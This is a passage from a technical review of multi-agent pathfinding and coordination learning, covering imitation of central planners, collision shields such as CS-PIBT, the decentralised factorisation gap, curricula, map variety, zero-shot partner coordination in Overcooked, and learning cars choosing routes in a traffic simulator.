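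In the three-part ablation described earlier, removing the demonstrations made learning far slower and led to a significantly worse policy. Sartoretti and colleagues also tried imitation shares of 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% and 50%, and the trained policies performed about equally well. This suggests that the robots mainly needed to see some good joint behaviour, which reinforcement learning could then build on. These results don't show how much of the improvement came from robots making way for each other, since the planner's examples also teach ordinary navigation.

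### A billion examples and no reward

Andreychuk, Yakovlev and colleagues (2024) used no reinforcement learning in *MAPF-GPT*. They trained their model to copy LaCAM, a fast central planner that searches over arrangements of the whole team. They created 3.75 million tasks with 16, 24 or 32 robots, using 10,000 mazes and 2,500 maps with random obstacles, all about 20 cells wide. LaCAM had ten seconds for each task and failed on about 3% of them.

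Almost 40% of the planner's actions were waits, largely because robots that had reached their goals stood still until the others finished. The researchers discarded four fifths of these waits to correct the imbalance, and also removed duplicate observations. They ended up with a billion observation-action pairs, 90% of them from mazes.

The network is a transformer, the type of network behind large language models. Its input is a list of 256 symbols, of which 121 describe the 11 by 11 cells around the robot, giving each free cell's distance to the robot's goal relative to the robot's current distance. Most of the rest give the positions, goals and last five actions of the robot and up to 12 neighbours, along with the move that would bring each closer to its goal. The network outputs a probability for each of the five actions, and each robot draws its action from these probabilities separately.

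The largest of the three models has 85 million weights and took 243 hours to train on four top-end graphics processors. The smaller ones have 6 million and 2 million weights.

On random maps and mazes, all three models had higher success rates than SCRIMP and DCC, a system with learned communication. On tiles cut from city maps, the largest model matched SCRIMP. In a warehouse with more than 128 robots, SCRIMP did better. Andreychuk and colleagues suggest that SCRIMP's tie-breaking rule, which lets robots choose again after a conflict, is especially useful there.

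The clearest test of whether robots make way for each other is a set of "puzzle" maps, five cells wide, with narrow corridors, dead ends and recesses where one robot can let another pass. The table shows the results with four robots.

| Method | Success rate | Sum of costs |
|---|---|---|
| LaCAM (the teacher) | 100% | 33 |
| MAPF-GPT, 85 million weights | 99% | 66 |
| MAPF-GPT, 6 million weights | 91% | 101 |
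| MAPF-GPT, 2 million weights | 89% | 122 |
| SCRIMP | 76% | 132 |
| DCC | 54% | 169 |

Imitation alone can therefore teach robots to let each other pass, with no blocking penalty or team bonus. But the best copy needed twice as many total steps as its teacher, so the robots got through but didn't coordinate very efficiently. The comparison also favours MAPF-GPT somewhat, because SCRIMP and DCC had trained only on random maps, which contain fewer narrow passages.

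The network depends heavily on distances computed from the full map. A model with 6 million weights solved 75% of the mazes when trained with these distances and 15% when trained without them. A robot in MAPF-GPT therefore has much more information about its route than a PRIMAL robot, which has only the direction and distance to its goal, although both can see other robots only when they are close.

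Imitation also carried over poorly to lifelong tasks in the warehouse, where the 6-million-weight model reached 1.11 goals per step. Further training on 90 million examples from a windowed planner in mazes raised this to 1.27, still less than half of Follower's 2.73. A later version, MAPF-GPT-DDG, adds examples from situations that the policy handles badly (see the next section).

### Four minutes of training and a better shield

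Veerapaneni, Jakobsson and colleagues (2024), in *Work Smarter Not Harder*, also tested what large-scale imitation could do but reached a different conclusion. Their teacher was EECBS, another central planner, and their largest dataset had 712,751 snapshots. Each snapshot contained the positions and next moves of a whole team, often hundreds of robots. The network took a 9 by 9 block of cells as input and exchanged messages with up to five neighbours.

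They ran the same trained networks with two collision shields. The naive one makes robots wait if their chosen moves would collide. The other, CS-PIBT, works through the robots in order of priority:

1. The robot with the highest priority takes the action that its network prefers.
2. If a robot with lower priority is standing in the cell it wants, that robot inherits the higher priority and has to find somewhere to go at once. It may push a third robot in turn.
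3. If the chain ends without a free cell, the first robot tries its next choice.

Suppose three robots stand in line in a corridor with a free cell in front of the first, and the last robot wants to move forward. CS-PIBT moves the whole line forward one cell, whereas the naive shield keeps the last robot in place unless the robots in front also choose to move.

With the naive shield, more training data helped on open maps and with small teams, but results were generally poor. With CS-PIBT, the networks did far better, and the success rate no longer depended on the amount of data. A network trained for four minutes on the smallest dataset, about a hundredth the size of the full one, clearly outperformed EPH, a recent reinforcement learning system that failed with even the smallest teams on most maps.

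The result from Veerapaneni and colleagues shows that much of the difficulty for earlier policies was avoiding collisions on the next step, and that a simple procedure can handle this instead. It doesn't show that a small network with a good shield outperforms a model trained on a billion examples, because they did not run MAPF-GPT, which appeared at about the same time.

CS-PIBT also makes it unclear how much the network contributes. It comes from an older planning rule, PIBT, in which every robot prefers the move that brings it closest to its goal. PIBT alone, with no learning, did about as well as the trained networks, and the two tended to succeed and fail on the same maps. The networks' solutions were even less efficient than PIBT's, although their teacher's were more efficient. The networks had apparently learned to head for the goal but picked up little of the teacher's foresight.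 Veerapaneni and colleagues therefore recommend that every future study with a shield also test it with greedy moves.

The most common remaining failure was a robot resting on its goal while another tried to get past. The stuck robots often moved back and forth. Neither several rounds of DAgger nor showing each robot its neighbours' goals helped much.

These robots had no rewards, so selfish incentives cannot explain the blocking. Veerapaneni and colleagues suggest that the robot's mistake is entering its goal too soon. EECBS can have a robot wait elsewhere until the others have passed, but a network whose view is only nine cells across may be unable to detect that other robots are coming. The shield cannot make up for this because it plans only one step. The blocking here comes from missing information and a lack of planning ahead, whereas in PRIMAL it was largely a coordination failure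 that the rewards made worse.

### When perfect copies do not fit together

Even a robot with all the information it needs can fail if it copies a planner that has more than one good solution. Vyaltsev, Andreychuk and colleagues (2026), in *Decentralized Master-Mind*, isolate this problem in a corridor one robot wide, with a single side cell. Two robots start at opposite ends and have to swap places. At one point, either robot could go first while the other waits.

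Suppose the planner chooses "go, wait" half the time and "wait, go" the other half. Each robot, looking only at its own part of the examples, finds that it should go in 50% of cases and wait in 50%. A network that copies this perfectly has learned the right probabilities. But when the two robots draw their actions separately, each of the four combinations comes up a quarter of the time:

$$P(\text{go, go}) = P(\text{wait, wait}) = P(\text{go, wait}) = P(\text{wait, go}) = \tfrac12 \times \tfrac12 = \tfrac14$$

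The first combination causes a collision and the second a stall, so half of the joint moves fail. Matignon and colleagues call this problem Pareto selection. Always taking the more likely action does not help when the probabilities are equal, because two identical robots in mirror-image positions may both choose the same action every time.

The harm is limited when there are only two robots. If a shield cancels their failed moves, they can try again, and they waste one step on average before choosing a valid pair of moves. In a crowd, each wasted step can also delay the robots behind them.

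Vyaltsev and colleagues call the resulting loss the *decentralised factorisation gap*. Let $A$ be the planner's joint action, $A_u$ robot $u$'s part of it, $X_u$ the information that robot $u$ has, and $X$ the information of all robots together. Each robot chooses according to its own policy $q_u$. The gap is the smallest possible distance between the planner's joint behaviour $P^*$ and that of robots choosing separately:

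$$\min_{q}\; \mathbb{E}_X\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\Bigl(P^*(A\mid X)\,\Big\|\,\prod_u q_u(A_u\mid X_u)\Bigr) \;=\; \mathrm{TC}(A\mid X) \;+\; \sum_u I(A_u;\, X_{-u}\mid X_u)$$

$D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero only if they are the same. The right-hand side has two terms:

- $\mathrm{TC}$, the *total correlation*, measures how strongly the robots' actions depend on each other even when all the information is known. It is zero if knowing what one robot does says nothing more about what the others do.
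- $I$, the *mutual information*, measures how much the other robots' information $X_{-u}$ would help to predict robot $u$'s action, beyond what robot $u$ already knows.

In the corridor, the planner gives each valid pair a probability of 1/2, and the separate copies give it 1/4. The first term is therefore

$$\mathrm{TC} = 2\left(\tfrac12 \log\frac{1/2}{1/4}\right) = \log 2 \approx 0.69$$

The second term is zero if both robots can see the whole situation.

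The second term can be just as large in a different corridor. Suppose the planner makes a robot wait at the entrance whenever another robot is approaching from the far end, which happens half the time. The robot at the entrance cannot see that far, so its best copy of the planner is again to go half the time. The full information determines the planner's actions, so the first term is zero, while the missing information contributes $\log 2$. Better sensors or messages would solve this second case but not the first.

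The proof splits the error into parts. Because the logarithm of a product is a sum, the total error equals the sum of the robots' individual cloning losses, minus the uncertainty (entropy) in the planner's joint action. Each individual loss consists of the uncertainty that remains for a fully informed robot, the extra uncertainty from missing information, and a learning error. When both robots are fully informed, each robot's action in the first corridor has an uncertainty of $\log 2$, for a total of $2\log 2$. The planner's joint action has an uncertainty of only $\log 2$, because one robot's action determines the other's, which leaves a gap of $\log 2$.

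More examples and larger networks can reduce only the learning error, so they cannot remove the gap entirely. The gap is smallest when every robot copies its own part of the plan perfectly, which is what the cloning loss trains it to do.

If the teacher always resolved the conflict in the same visible way, for example by letting the eastbound robot go first, the first term would be zero. PRIMAL2's corridor rules are somewhat similar, since they determine which robot may enter a corridor before two robots can meet inside it.

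### Revising intentions before moving

Vyaltsev and colleagues' own solution, DMM, keeps the planner's freedom to choose either way but lets robots adjust to each other before they commit. On each time step:

1. Each robot starts with a random *intent*, a list of five numbers that shows how strongly it leans towards each action.
2. It sends this intent, along with a learned message, to up to 12 robots within five cells.
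3. Its network combines the messages with the robot's own observation and gives a probability for each action. The robot draws one action from these probabilities as a "vote".
4. The intent moves a quarter of the way towards the vote.
5. After four rounds of this, the robot takes the action with the highest number in its intent.

The fourth step updates the intent using $z^r = 0.75\,z^{r-1} + 0.25\,e(y^r)$, where $z^r$ is the intent after round $r$ and $e(y^r)$ is the vote in the same numerical form. If the left robot starts out leaning towards "go", the right robot receives that information and becomes more likely to vote "wait", which makes the left robot more likely to vote "go" again. The random start breaks the tie, and the later rounds turn a slight preference into a joint decision.

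Messages alone do not achieve this. *Learning to Communicate Locally for Large-Scale Multi-Agent Pathfinding* (Vyaltsev, Sagirova and colleagues, 2026) introduced LC-MAPF, which also has four rounds of learned messages. But its messages contain no random choices, and each robot still draws its action separately at the end. The researchers trained both systems on the two solutions to the corridor, five times each, and drew 1,000 joint actions from every trained policy at the point where either robot could go first.

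| Joint move | Planner | LC-MAPF | DMM, four rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left robot waits, right robot goes | 50% | 25.7% | 51.4% |
| Left robot goes, right robot waits | 50% | 24.2% | 43.4% |
| Both wait | 0% | 22.7% | 2.2% |
| Both go | 0% | 27.4% | 3.0% |

LC-MAPF and two other policies with learned communication produced valid moves about 50% of the time, as the theory predicts. DMM reached 94.8%, which rose to 99.6% with eight rounds and 99.9% with twelve, without further training. It still used both solutions, so it had not settled on a fixed order.

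The result depends on two kinds of help during training. In 80% of cases, the training program replaces a robot's vote with the planner's action, so that neighbours receive useful intents. Equally often, it tilts the random starting intent towards the planner's action. When the researchers phased out both, DMM's valid moves fell back to 50%, presumably because the intents had become too unreliable for the network to learn from. Phasing out only the replaced votes left 80.7% of moves valid, and phasing out only the tilted starts left 93%. With both kinds of help at 40%, 84.5% of moves were still valid.

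A further test on mazes changed what the trained robots sent each other. Removing the learned message but keeping the intent caused only a limited drop in success. Removing the intent, or sending the random starting intent in every round, sharply reduced success in large teams. The robots evidently relied on seeing how each other's intents changed between rounds.

After imitation, DMM goes through a round of reinforcement learning with a team return. The program runs the same task 24 times, compares the results, and makes the choices from better-than-average runs more likely. With $T_u$ as the number of steps that robot $u$ spends off its goal and $B_u$ as the number of its moves that the simulator had to cancel, the return is

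$$R = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_u \log(1 + T_u) \;-\; \frac{0.3}{n}\sum_u B_u$$

though the program first rescales the two parts so that they are comparable. All robots share this return.

The logarithm affects whether a robot should make way for another. Suppose one robot could finish after 12 steps, or after 20 if it first lets a second robot pass. The second robot would then finish after 80 steps instead of 100. Making way saves the team 12 steps overall, but it raises the first robot's logarithm by 0.48 and lowers the second's by only 0.22, so this part of the return is higher if the first robot doesn't make way. Making way would give the higher return if the second robot could finish after 20 steps when let through, but would otherwise remain stuck until the episode ends at 128 steps.

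### Where the shield did part of the work

On the POGEMA test maps, the robots ran without a shield. With 192 robots in the warehouse, the final version of DMM solved every task, while LC-MAPF solved 94%. With 256 robots on city maps, DMM solved 92% and LC-MAPF 80%. These figures include the effect of the extra reinforcement learning. Before that stage, DMM had the same kind of network and the same training data as LC-MAPF and was still generally ahead, though sometimes by a small margin.

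The best-known result is on a public benchmark of 1,600 tasks on 32 maps, with 32 to 8,000 robots. DMM solved 1,598 tasks, and LG-LaCAM, the most successful search-based planner tested, solved 1,569 within its limit of ten minutes per task. The researchers left out one maze on which every method had failed.

In these tests, DMM used CS-PIBT and a second procedure that makes the robots choose again if they are about to return to an earlier arrangement. Both use the positions of all robots, so the system was partly centralised. The second procedure made almost no difference to DMM. The researchers did not test DMM without CS-PIBT on this benchmark, but HMAGAT, another policy trained by imitation, solved 1,576 tasks with the same two aids. HMAGAT's robots draw their actions separately and had failed half the time in the small corridor. A good shield evidently compensates for most of that weakness,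 at least when the robots have up to 5,000 steps to finish.

A further experiment makes the comparison that Veerapaneni and colleagues had asked for. On mazes 2,304 cells wide, a small version of DMM with CS-PIBT brought all 1,048,576 robots to their goals, in about 21,000 steps on average. With PIBT and greedy moves, 11% of the robots were still not at their goals after 32,768 steps. The learned policy therefore adds a great deal to the shield in mazes of this size.

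### Calling on the planner only when needed

DMM's teacher provides a fixed set of examples. *PRIMAL3* (He, Duhan and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the planner during the robots' own training episodes, when a robot's choice of action seems uncertain. The system is a successor to PRIMAL by some of the researchers behind SYLPH. Its teacher is LaCAM3, from the same family of planners that taught MAPF-GPT.

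Training begins with reinforcement learning alone, so that the robots pick up basic navigation. In a second phase, the program measures each robot's uncertainty on every step by the entropy of its policy:

$$H = -\sum_a \pi(a\mid o)\log \pi(a\mid o)$$

Entropy is zero if the policy is certain of one action and highest if all five are equally likely. The threshold is about 0.464, the entropy of a policy that gives one action a probability of 90% and each of the others 2.5%. A robot takes LaCAM3's action if its policy's entropy is above the threshold, and its own action otherwise. Later in the episode, LaCAM3 makes one more plan, and every robot that has not yet arrived follows it to the end.

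The network also learns from these actions through a softened cloning loss, whose target gives the planner's action a probability of 90% and each alternative 2.5% to discourage overconfidence. The training examples include the jams and awkward positions that the robots get themselves into, as in DAgger but unlike in plain behaviour cloning.

A robot that is evenly split between "go" and "wait" has an entropy of $\log 2$, or 0.69, so the corridor conflict triggers the planner. But the planner's answer doesn't necessarily remove the uncertainty. If LaCAM3 sends each robot first in half of the cases, and nothing in their observations shows which should go, the average target gives "go" and "wait" 46% each. The policy's entropy would then settle near 0.99, and the conflict would still trigger the planner. As He and colleagues acknowledge, their method treats the planner's actions as separate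 targets and does not teach the network how they depend on each other.

Other parts of PRIMAL3 help to separate the robots. Each robot exchanges messages with one robot whose route conflicts with its own and another whose route runs the same way. It also receives the number of robots it would cut off from their goals by occupying its own goal. PRIMAL used a similar calculation to assign penalties during training, but did not give its robots the result. Calculating this number in PRIMAL3 requires the full map and every robot's position.

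When robots still compete for a cell, a modified PIBT shield ranks them mainly by time away from their goals, a learned score and the distance left to travel. It carries waiting times over from one step to the next, so the same robot is less likely to keep losing.

He and colleagues removed these parts one after another and tested each version with 64 robots in mazes of 32 by 32 cells. Each row of the table also lacks the parts removed in the rows above it.

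| Version | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Full system | 93.5% |
| With the ordinary PIBT shield | 88.0% |
| Without LaCAM3's guidance | 77.0% |
| Without messages between robots | 48.0% |
| Without the extra map and route information | 23.5% |

The planner's guidance accounted for 11 percentage points, while messages and map information together accounted for more than 50. These figures depend partly on the fixed order in which the researchers removed the parts. Even so, the table suggests that by this stage the robots gained more from knowing about each other than from the planner's guidance.

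On random maps, PRIMAL3 solved 92% of tasks with 300 robots, close to the best central planners. With 10,000 robots on a larger map, it solved 95%, compared with 25% for HMAGAT. Mazes remained difficult. With 128 robots, the success rate was about 50% even though nearly all of the robots arrived, because, as with PRIMAL, a few stragglers were enough to make an episode count as a failure.

### Demonstrations from a person

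All of these systems need a planner that can solve the task for the whole team. Outside pathfinding, such a planner may not exist, and one person can rarely steer several robots at once. To address this, *Imitation Bootstrapped Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Mattson and Brown, 2026) starts by having a demonstrator control one robot at a time. The demonstrator controls a robot for an episode while the others follow the policies they have learned so far, then moves on to the next. After each round, behaviour cloning updates the policies. The demonstrator therefore responds to the team's actual behaviour, and the examples include cooperation.

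A cloned policy is usually no better than its demonstrator. Zhang and colleagues therefore freeze the imitation policies and train a second set by reinforcement learning. At each step, both of a robot's policies propose an action, which gives $2^N$ possible joint actions for $N$ robots. Central critics score every combination, and the team usually carries out one with a high score. One robot can therefore follow its imitation policy while another, whose reinforcement learning policy is already better, follows that instead.

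The critics also decide how strongly the new policies should resemble the old ones. With $\mu$ for the imitation policies, $\pi$ for the new ones and $\bar Q$ for the critics' score, the training loss is

$$L = -\,\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\sum_i Q_i\bigl(o,\pi(o)\bigr)\Bigr] + c\;\mathbb{E}\Bigl[g(o)\,\bigl\|\pi(o)-\mu(o)\bigr\|^2\Bigr], \qquad g(o) = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\bar Q(o,\mu(o)) - \bar Q(o,\pi(o))}{\beta}\right)$$

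Here $c$ sets the overall strength of imitation, $\beta$ sets how sharply the gate $g$ reacts, and $\sigma$ turns the difference in scores into a number between 0 and 1. The gate is 0.5 when both policies score equally. It falls to about 0.05 when the imitation policy scores lower by $3\beta$, which leaves the new policy almost free to depart from the imitation policy. After training, each robot runs only its new policy, without the critics.

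The first part of the loss adds up the predicted returns of all robots, so it includes each robot's effect on the others, which independent learners leave out. The demonstrations are therefore needed only to make good behaviour easier to find. In PRIMAL, they also had to counteract individual rewards that favoured staying put.

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on four simulated cooperative tasks, using trained policies in place of a human demonstrator. In navigation and Buzzwire, a task in which the robots are physically coupled, the method overtook the imitation policies 2.6 to 4.2 times faster than other methods that use demonstrations. In the other two tasks, balancing and transporting objects, it was the only method to overtake them. It also outperformed the demonstrator in Buzzwire and balancing. When a person gave the demonstrations in Buzzwire, the method overtook the imitation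 policy more than twice as fast as the best alternative.

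## Training on many different maps

A robot can only learn to make way if other robots sometimes need to get past it during training. The maps determine how often this happens, even when a planner provides examples of what to do. Sartoretti and colleagues at first chose map sizes and obstacle densities uniformly at random, and found that PRIMAL's robots met too rarely to learn coordination. They then favoured small maps with many obstacles, which changed what the robots learned even though the reward stayed the same.

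### What a small map changes

On a large open map, robots seldom meet, so a robot that ignores the others gets almost the same return as one that makes way. The training data from such a map therefore contain little that favours making way.

The table shows how much map width matters in PRIMAL, which uses eight robots, a 10 by 10 field of view, a finishing bonus of 20 and a discount factor of 0.95. The figures come from a rough calculation that places robots and goals at random and ignores obstacles.

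| Map width | Other robots in view, on average | Average distance to goal | Value of a bonus that arrives on that step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 cells | 3.9 | 7 steps | 14.7 |
| 40 cells | 0.4 | 27 steps | 5.3 |
| 70 cells | 0.1 | 47 steps | 1.9 |

The last column matters for the robot parked in the corridor, which loses about 2.35 by making way. If the robot behind it still has an average journey ahead and all the others have finished, the bonus is about six times this loss on the smallest map but smaller than the loss on the largest. Small maps therefore give robots more practice in meeting each other and make it more likely that making way increases a robot's total reward under the same reward function.

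### Three ways to choose the maps

For each PRIMAL episode, the program picked a map width of 10, 40 or 70 cells, with 10 twice as likely as either of the others. Obstacles covered between 0 and 50% of the map, most often around 33%. About 76% of maps had more than 20% obstacles, compared with the 60% expected if all densities were equally likely.

In the test described earlier, training without this choice of maps led to longer episodes, but the test changed map size and obstacle density together. The team also had eight robots on every map, so a map 10 cells wide was 49 times as crowded as one 70 cells wide. PRIMAL's results therefore can't separate the effect of small maps from that of crowding.

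Sartoretti and colleagues suspected that the fixed team size made PRIMAL weak in crowds, and suggested varying it. Tests by Li and colleagues on 20 by 20 maps support this. With 10% obstacles, PRIMAL's success rate was 88% with 16 robots, 72% with 32 and 7% with 64. Some decline is normal because every robot has to arrive. If each robot failed independently at a constant rate, doubling the team would square the success rate, so 88% with 16 robots would become 77% with 32, and 72% with 32 would become 52% with 64. The actual result with 32 robots is close to this, but the result with 64 is far below it.

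Robots occupy 8% of the cells when there are 32 of them, the same as on PRIMAL's smallest training maps, and 16% when there are 64, a density they had never experienced. With 20% obstacles, the success rate was already falling faster than predicted at 32 robots, so crowding and obstacles seem to worsen each other's effects.

PRIMAL also did extremely poorly on maps at least 80 cells wide until the researchers capped the goal distance given to each robot at 75. The network had never trained on maps wider than 70 cells, so it had rarely received such large distances. This failure had nothing to do with selfishness, but success rates alone would not show the difference.

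Damani and colleagues generated PRIMAL2's training maps by sampling settings uniformly from ranges of values. Maps were 10 to 70 cells wide, obstacles took up 20% to 70% of the cells, and corridors were typically 3 to 21 cells long. They found that uniform sampling worked well, even though only about one map in six was less than 20 cells wide. This is likely because long corridors force robots to deal with each other even on a large map. Damani and colleagues believe that robots learn to reach distant goals on the large maps, and to coordinate and avoid collisions on the small ones.

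They also tried a *curriculum*, which starts with easy maps and gradually moves to harder ones, but this did not significantly improve the results. They did not train a version without varied maps, so it is unclear how much the variety contributed. The team size was still eight.

He and colleagues did vary the team size for PRIMAL3. Training began with eight robots and continued with 10, 12 or 14, chosen at random for each episode, on maps 10 to 30 cells wide. At most 14% of the cells held a robot. In the hardest test on random maps, 300 robots filled 29% of the cells, about twice the highest density in training, and PRIMAL3 solved 92% of the tasks. However, its robots also exchange messages and have a strong collision shield, and the ablation included no version trained with only eight robots, so training with larger teams may have contributed little.

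### Moving the goals further away

Without demonstrations, a robot on a large map may wander for a whole episode without finding its goal. Phan, Driscoll and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence-Based Curriculum Learning for Multi-Agent Path Finding*, address this by first placing the goals next to the robots, then moving the goals farther away as the robots improve. Their system, CACTUS, uses no demonstrations and no penalties for blocking or collisions. A robot receives 1 when it reaches its goal, 0 for each step it stays there and −1 for every other step, with no discounting.

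At the start of training, each robot's goal is at most one cell away, including diagonally. After every 32 episodes, the program calculates the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of the completion rate, which is the share of robots that end the episode on their goals. It increases the maximum distance by one cell if

$$\mu - 2\sigma \ge 0.75$$

Subtracting $2\sigma$ makes the rule sensitive to occasional jams. Suppose one of the eight robots fails in half of the episodes. The mean is then about 94% and the standard deviation about 6%, so the rule's value is 81% and the goals move further away. If instead everyone arrives in 28 episodes but half the team gets stuck in the other four, the mean is the same but the standard deviation is about 17%. The value is then 60%, and the goals stay where they are.

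As the distance grows, the robots' routes begin to overlap and they have to coordinate. The program places goals anywhere within the maximum distance, so the training still includes short trips and the robots are less likely to forget what they learned from them.

Apart from the goals, the training maps were much like PRIMAL's, with widths of 10, 40 and 80 cells, up to 30% obstacles and eight robots. The same method learned no useful policy when goals could be anywhere from the start of training. Since only the distance to the goals differed, this is good evidence that difficulty itself matters. PRIMAL2 may have gained little from a curriculum because its robots already learned from a planner's examples.

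CACTUS also did better than PRIMAL, but the comparison used a version of PRIMAL without imitation, which barely learned anything in 24 hours. CACTUS trained in about a day on an ordinary processor, while the original PRIMAL took about 20 days. Its networks are also smaller, with 580,000 weights instead of 13 million. Phan and colleagues also report that CACTUS needed 160,000 training episodes, compared with 3.8 million for PRIMAL. But Damani and colleagues' figures imply that PRIMAL needed only around 350,000, so the difference may be much smaller.

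In tests with few obstacles, more than 70% of CACTUS's robots reached their goals even in teams of 64, eight times the size of the training team. In mazes and maps with rooms, fewer than 25% did, compared with generally no more than 10% for the other learned policies tested.

The reward may be part of the problem in narrow passages. If a robot on its goal makes way for eight steps, it loses 1 on each of the first seven and gains 1 when it returns, for a total of −6. If it stays, it loses nothing, however many robots are waiting.

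CACTUS's critics learn to predict the sum of all the robots' returns, but the published policy update compares each robot's own return with a baseline that does not depend on the action that robot took. On average, this update still favours actions that raise the robot's own return. Even so, the choice of critic made a large difference. CACTUS did worse than PRIMAL when its critics predicted each robot's return separately. Phan and colleagues attribute the difference to credit assignment.

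The reward is probably not the only cause. CACTUS's robots trained only on maps with randomly placed obstacles. They also see only a 7 by 7 grid of cells, and their network has no memory.

### Searching for the policy's mistakes

CACTUS changes the difficulty of whole tasks. Andreychuk, Yakovlev and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Learnable Multi-Agent Pathfinding Solvers with Active Fine-Tuning*, instead search for particular situations that a policy handles badly. They started with the smallest MAPF-GPT model and used its teacher, the planner LaCAM, to improve it. The new system, MAPF-GPT-DDG, collects extra examples as follows:

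1. The policy controls 32 robots on a new map, and the program saves the robots' positions every 16 steps.
2. From each saved position, the planner has two seconds to find a way to finish the task, and the program records the cost of its plan.
3. The program finds the 16-step stretch over which this cost rose most. If it rose by more than 3, the planner searches again from the start of that stretch, this time for ten seconds.
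4. The program adds the first 32 steps of the new plan to the training data, for all 32 robots.

The cost of finishing normally falls as robots approach their goals. If it rises, the policy's own moves have made the task harder, for example by causing a jam. The new plan then starts from a point before the problem arose and shows how to avoid it.

Each plan provides 1,024 examples, so a round of 409,600 examples takes 400 plans. The network then goes through 1,000 updates before the next round. A quarter of the examples in each update are new and the rest come from the original data, so that the network does not lose what it has already learned. The whole process took 340,000 updates and 77 hours on four top-end graphics processors.

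The improved small model clearly outperformed the largest MAPF-GPT model in mazes and in a warehouse, even though that model is more than 40 times as large. The two performed about equally on random maps and city maps.

Andreychuk and colleagues also continued training the same small model on the original data alone and, separately, with DAgger. Both approaches had lower success rates in mazes than the new method, and DAgger did worse than the original data alone. The researchers suggest that robots need several correct moves in a row to get out of a jam, while DAgger recorded only the next one. But DAgger's examples may also have been worse, because the planner had two seconds to produce them, compared with ten for the new method.

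The original data already included random maps, mazes and teams of 32 robots, so the improvement came from choosing which situations to practise, not from new types of map or larger teams.

### Types of map that were not in training

The POGEMA platform from Skrynnik and colleagues includes a problem generator, a fixed set of test problems and common scoring rules. Researchers can therefore compare policies on the same maps, including types that were missing from their training. The MAPF-GPT models and DMM were not trained on two of the map types, a warehouse of 33 by 46 cells and 64 by 64 tiles cut from city maps.

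Vyaltsev and colleagues trained DMM on mazes, random maps and maps of houses, with at most 32 robots. As reported earlier, it had high success rates with 192 robots in the warehouse and 256 on city maps, so a policy can work on new types of map with six to eight times as many robots as in training.

The city tasks test unfamiliar layouts and longer routes more than behaviour in crowds. The 256 robots fill only about 6% of a city tile, less than the 8% filled by 32 robots on a map 20 cells wide. In the warehouse, the robots fill about 13% of the cells, so DMM's result there is better evidence that it can handle crowding.

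Agents can also do well on new maps without training on more types of map. SCRIMP was trained only on random maps, but it did better than MAPF-GPT-DDG in the warehouse, perhaps because of its tie-breaking rule.

The kind of map used in training may matter more than the number of kinds. CACTUS trained on random obstacles and did badly in mazes, whereas the MAPF-GPT models trained mostly in mazes and did fairly well on more open maps. This suggests that training in narrow passages carries over better than training in open spaces, but the systems differ in too many other ways to be sure.

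### New kitchens and new partners

In all these tests, every robot on the team used the same trained policy. Robots that learned to give way to copies of themselves might still fail with a partner that learned separately. In *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025) tested whether training in varied environments also prepares agents for new partners. Their agents always receive a common reward, so the experiments concern coordination, not conflicts of interest.

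They began with a small game in which two agents start on opposite sides of an open grid with two green squares. Every step carries a penalty of 1, and both agents receive 3 for each step they spend on different green squares. In the basic version, the squares are equally far from both agents, so there are two equally good solutions.

Agents that train together on this one layout can settle on either solution. If two agents from separate training runs have both learned to always go up, they fail when paired. This is the problem that Matignon and colleagues call Pareto selection, here between separately trained agents.

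One established remedy, *fictitious co-play*, trains an agent with different partners. It worked better on the original layout but failed when the squares or starting positions moved. In *cross-environment cooperation*, Jha and colleagues instead trained agents with copies of themselves and changed the positions in every episode. These agents scored 0.931 out of 1 with new partners on the original layout, which they had never trained on. Even an ideal partner would score only 0.955, because it needs a few steps to reach its square.

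Jha and colleagues then moved to Overcooked, a game in which two cooks prepare and deliver soup in a small kitchen. Earlier research had mostly used five standard kitchens. Their program takes the walls from one of these and places the onions, pots, plates and delivery points at random, which gives up to $1.16 \times 10^{17}$ different kitchens, all solvable. They excluded the five originals from training, along with 100 generated kitchens reserved for testing.

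Every method trained for 3 billion steps, so the agents trained on varied kitchens did not get more practice. They still scored higher with new partners on the five standard kitchens than agents trained on those kitchens. On the 100 new kitchens, fictitious co-play scored zero every time, as did E3T, a leading method that adds randomness to the partner's actions and learns to predict them.

High scores with new partners could also mean that agents from separate training runs happened to learn the same habit. Jha and colleagues therefore also paired agents trained with different methods, and simulated a population in which the more successful methods spread. The share of agents trained in varied kitchens grew.

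This evidence has two limits. The test kitchens had the same five sets of walls as the training kitchens, so they were new arrangements more than new types of kitchen. The researchers also did not combine varied kitchens with varied partners, so we don't know whether using both would work better than varied kitchens alone. The methods with varied partners failed on new kitchens, but each had trained in only one kitchen.

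Further training on a single map can also undo some of the benefit. After Jha and colleagues trained the agents for another 100 million steps on one standard kitchen, the agents did better there with new partners but worse on the 100 new kitchens.

Finally, 80 people played with the agents in two of the standard kitchens. The agents trained on varied kitchens scored higher than those trained with fictitious co-play but lower than E3T, which had trained on these two kitchens. The varied-kitchen agents collided with people least often, and people rated them the most adaptable and least frustrating partners. Jha and colleagues observed that these agents were much better at getting out of a player's way, which sometimes lowered the score. Adapting to a person can also lower the score if that person is playing badly.

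## Cars learning to choose between two roads

Psarou, Akman and colleagues (2025) studied cars that each pick one of two roads once a day, with a reward of minus their travel time. This task is much smaller than a maze, where a robot makes many moves per episode and it is hard to tell which of several causes made it fail. Even so, cars that learned at the same time often took the wrong road, which also delayed the human drivers.

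### One choice a day

Twenty-two drivers make the same trip every day. Route 0 is slightly shorter than route 1, but its traffic must give way to route 1 traffic where the two roads meet.

The experiments run in *RouteRL* (Akman, Psarou and colleagues, 2025), software that connects learning algorithms to SUMO, a traffic simulator that models every vehicle separately. Each episode is one day. Cars choose their routes in order of departure, and a learning car observes which routes the earlier cars took. No car can change its route after departing. Learning cars accelerate and keep their distance just as human-driven cars do, so they can gain an advantage only through their choice of route.

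At first, all the drivers are simulated humans. They learn from their own travel times, and within 200 days all of them settle on route 0. Traffic researchers call this a *Wardrop equilibrium*. Learning cars that start from scratch then replace ten of the drivers, while the other twelve stay on route 0.

A single learning car soon finds that route 0 is faster. When ten cars learned at once, several algorithms either failed to find the best solution or took thousands of simulated days to find it, and a thousand working days is about four years of commuting.

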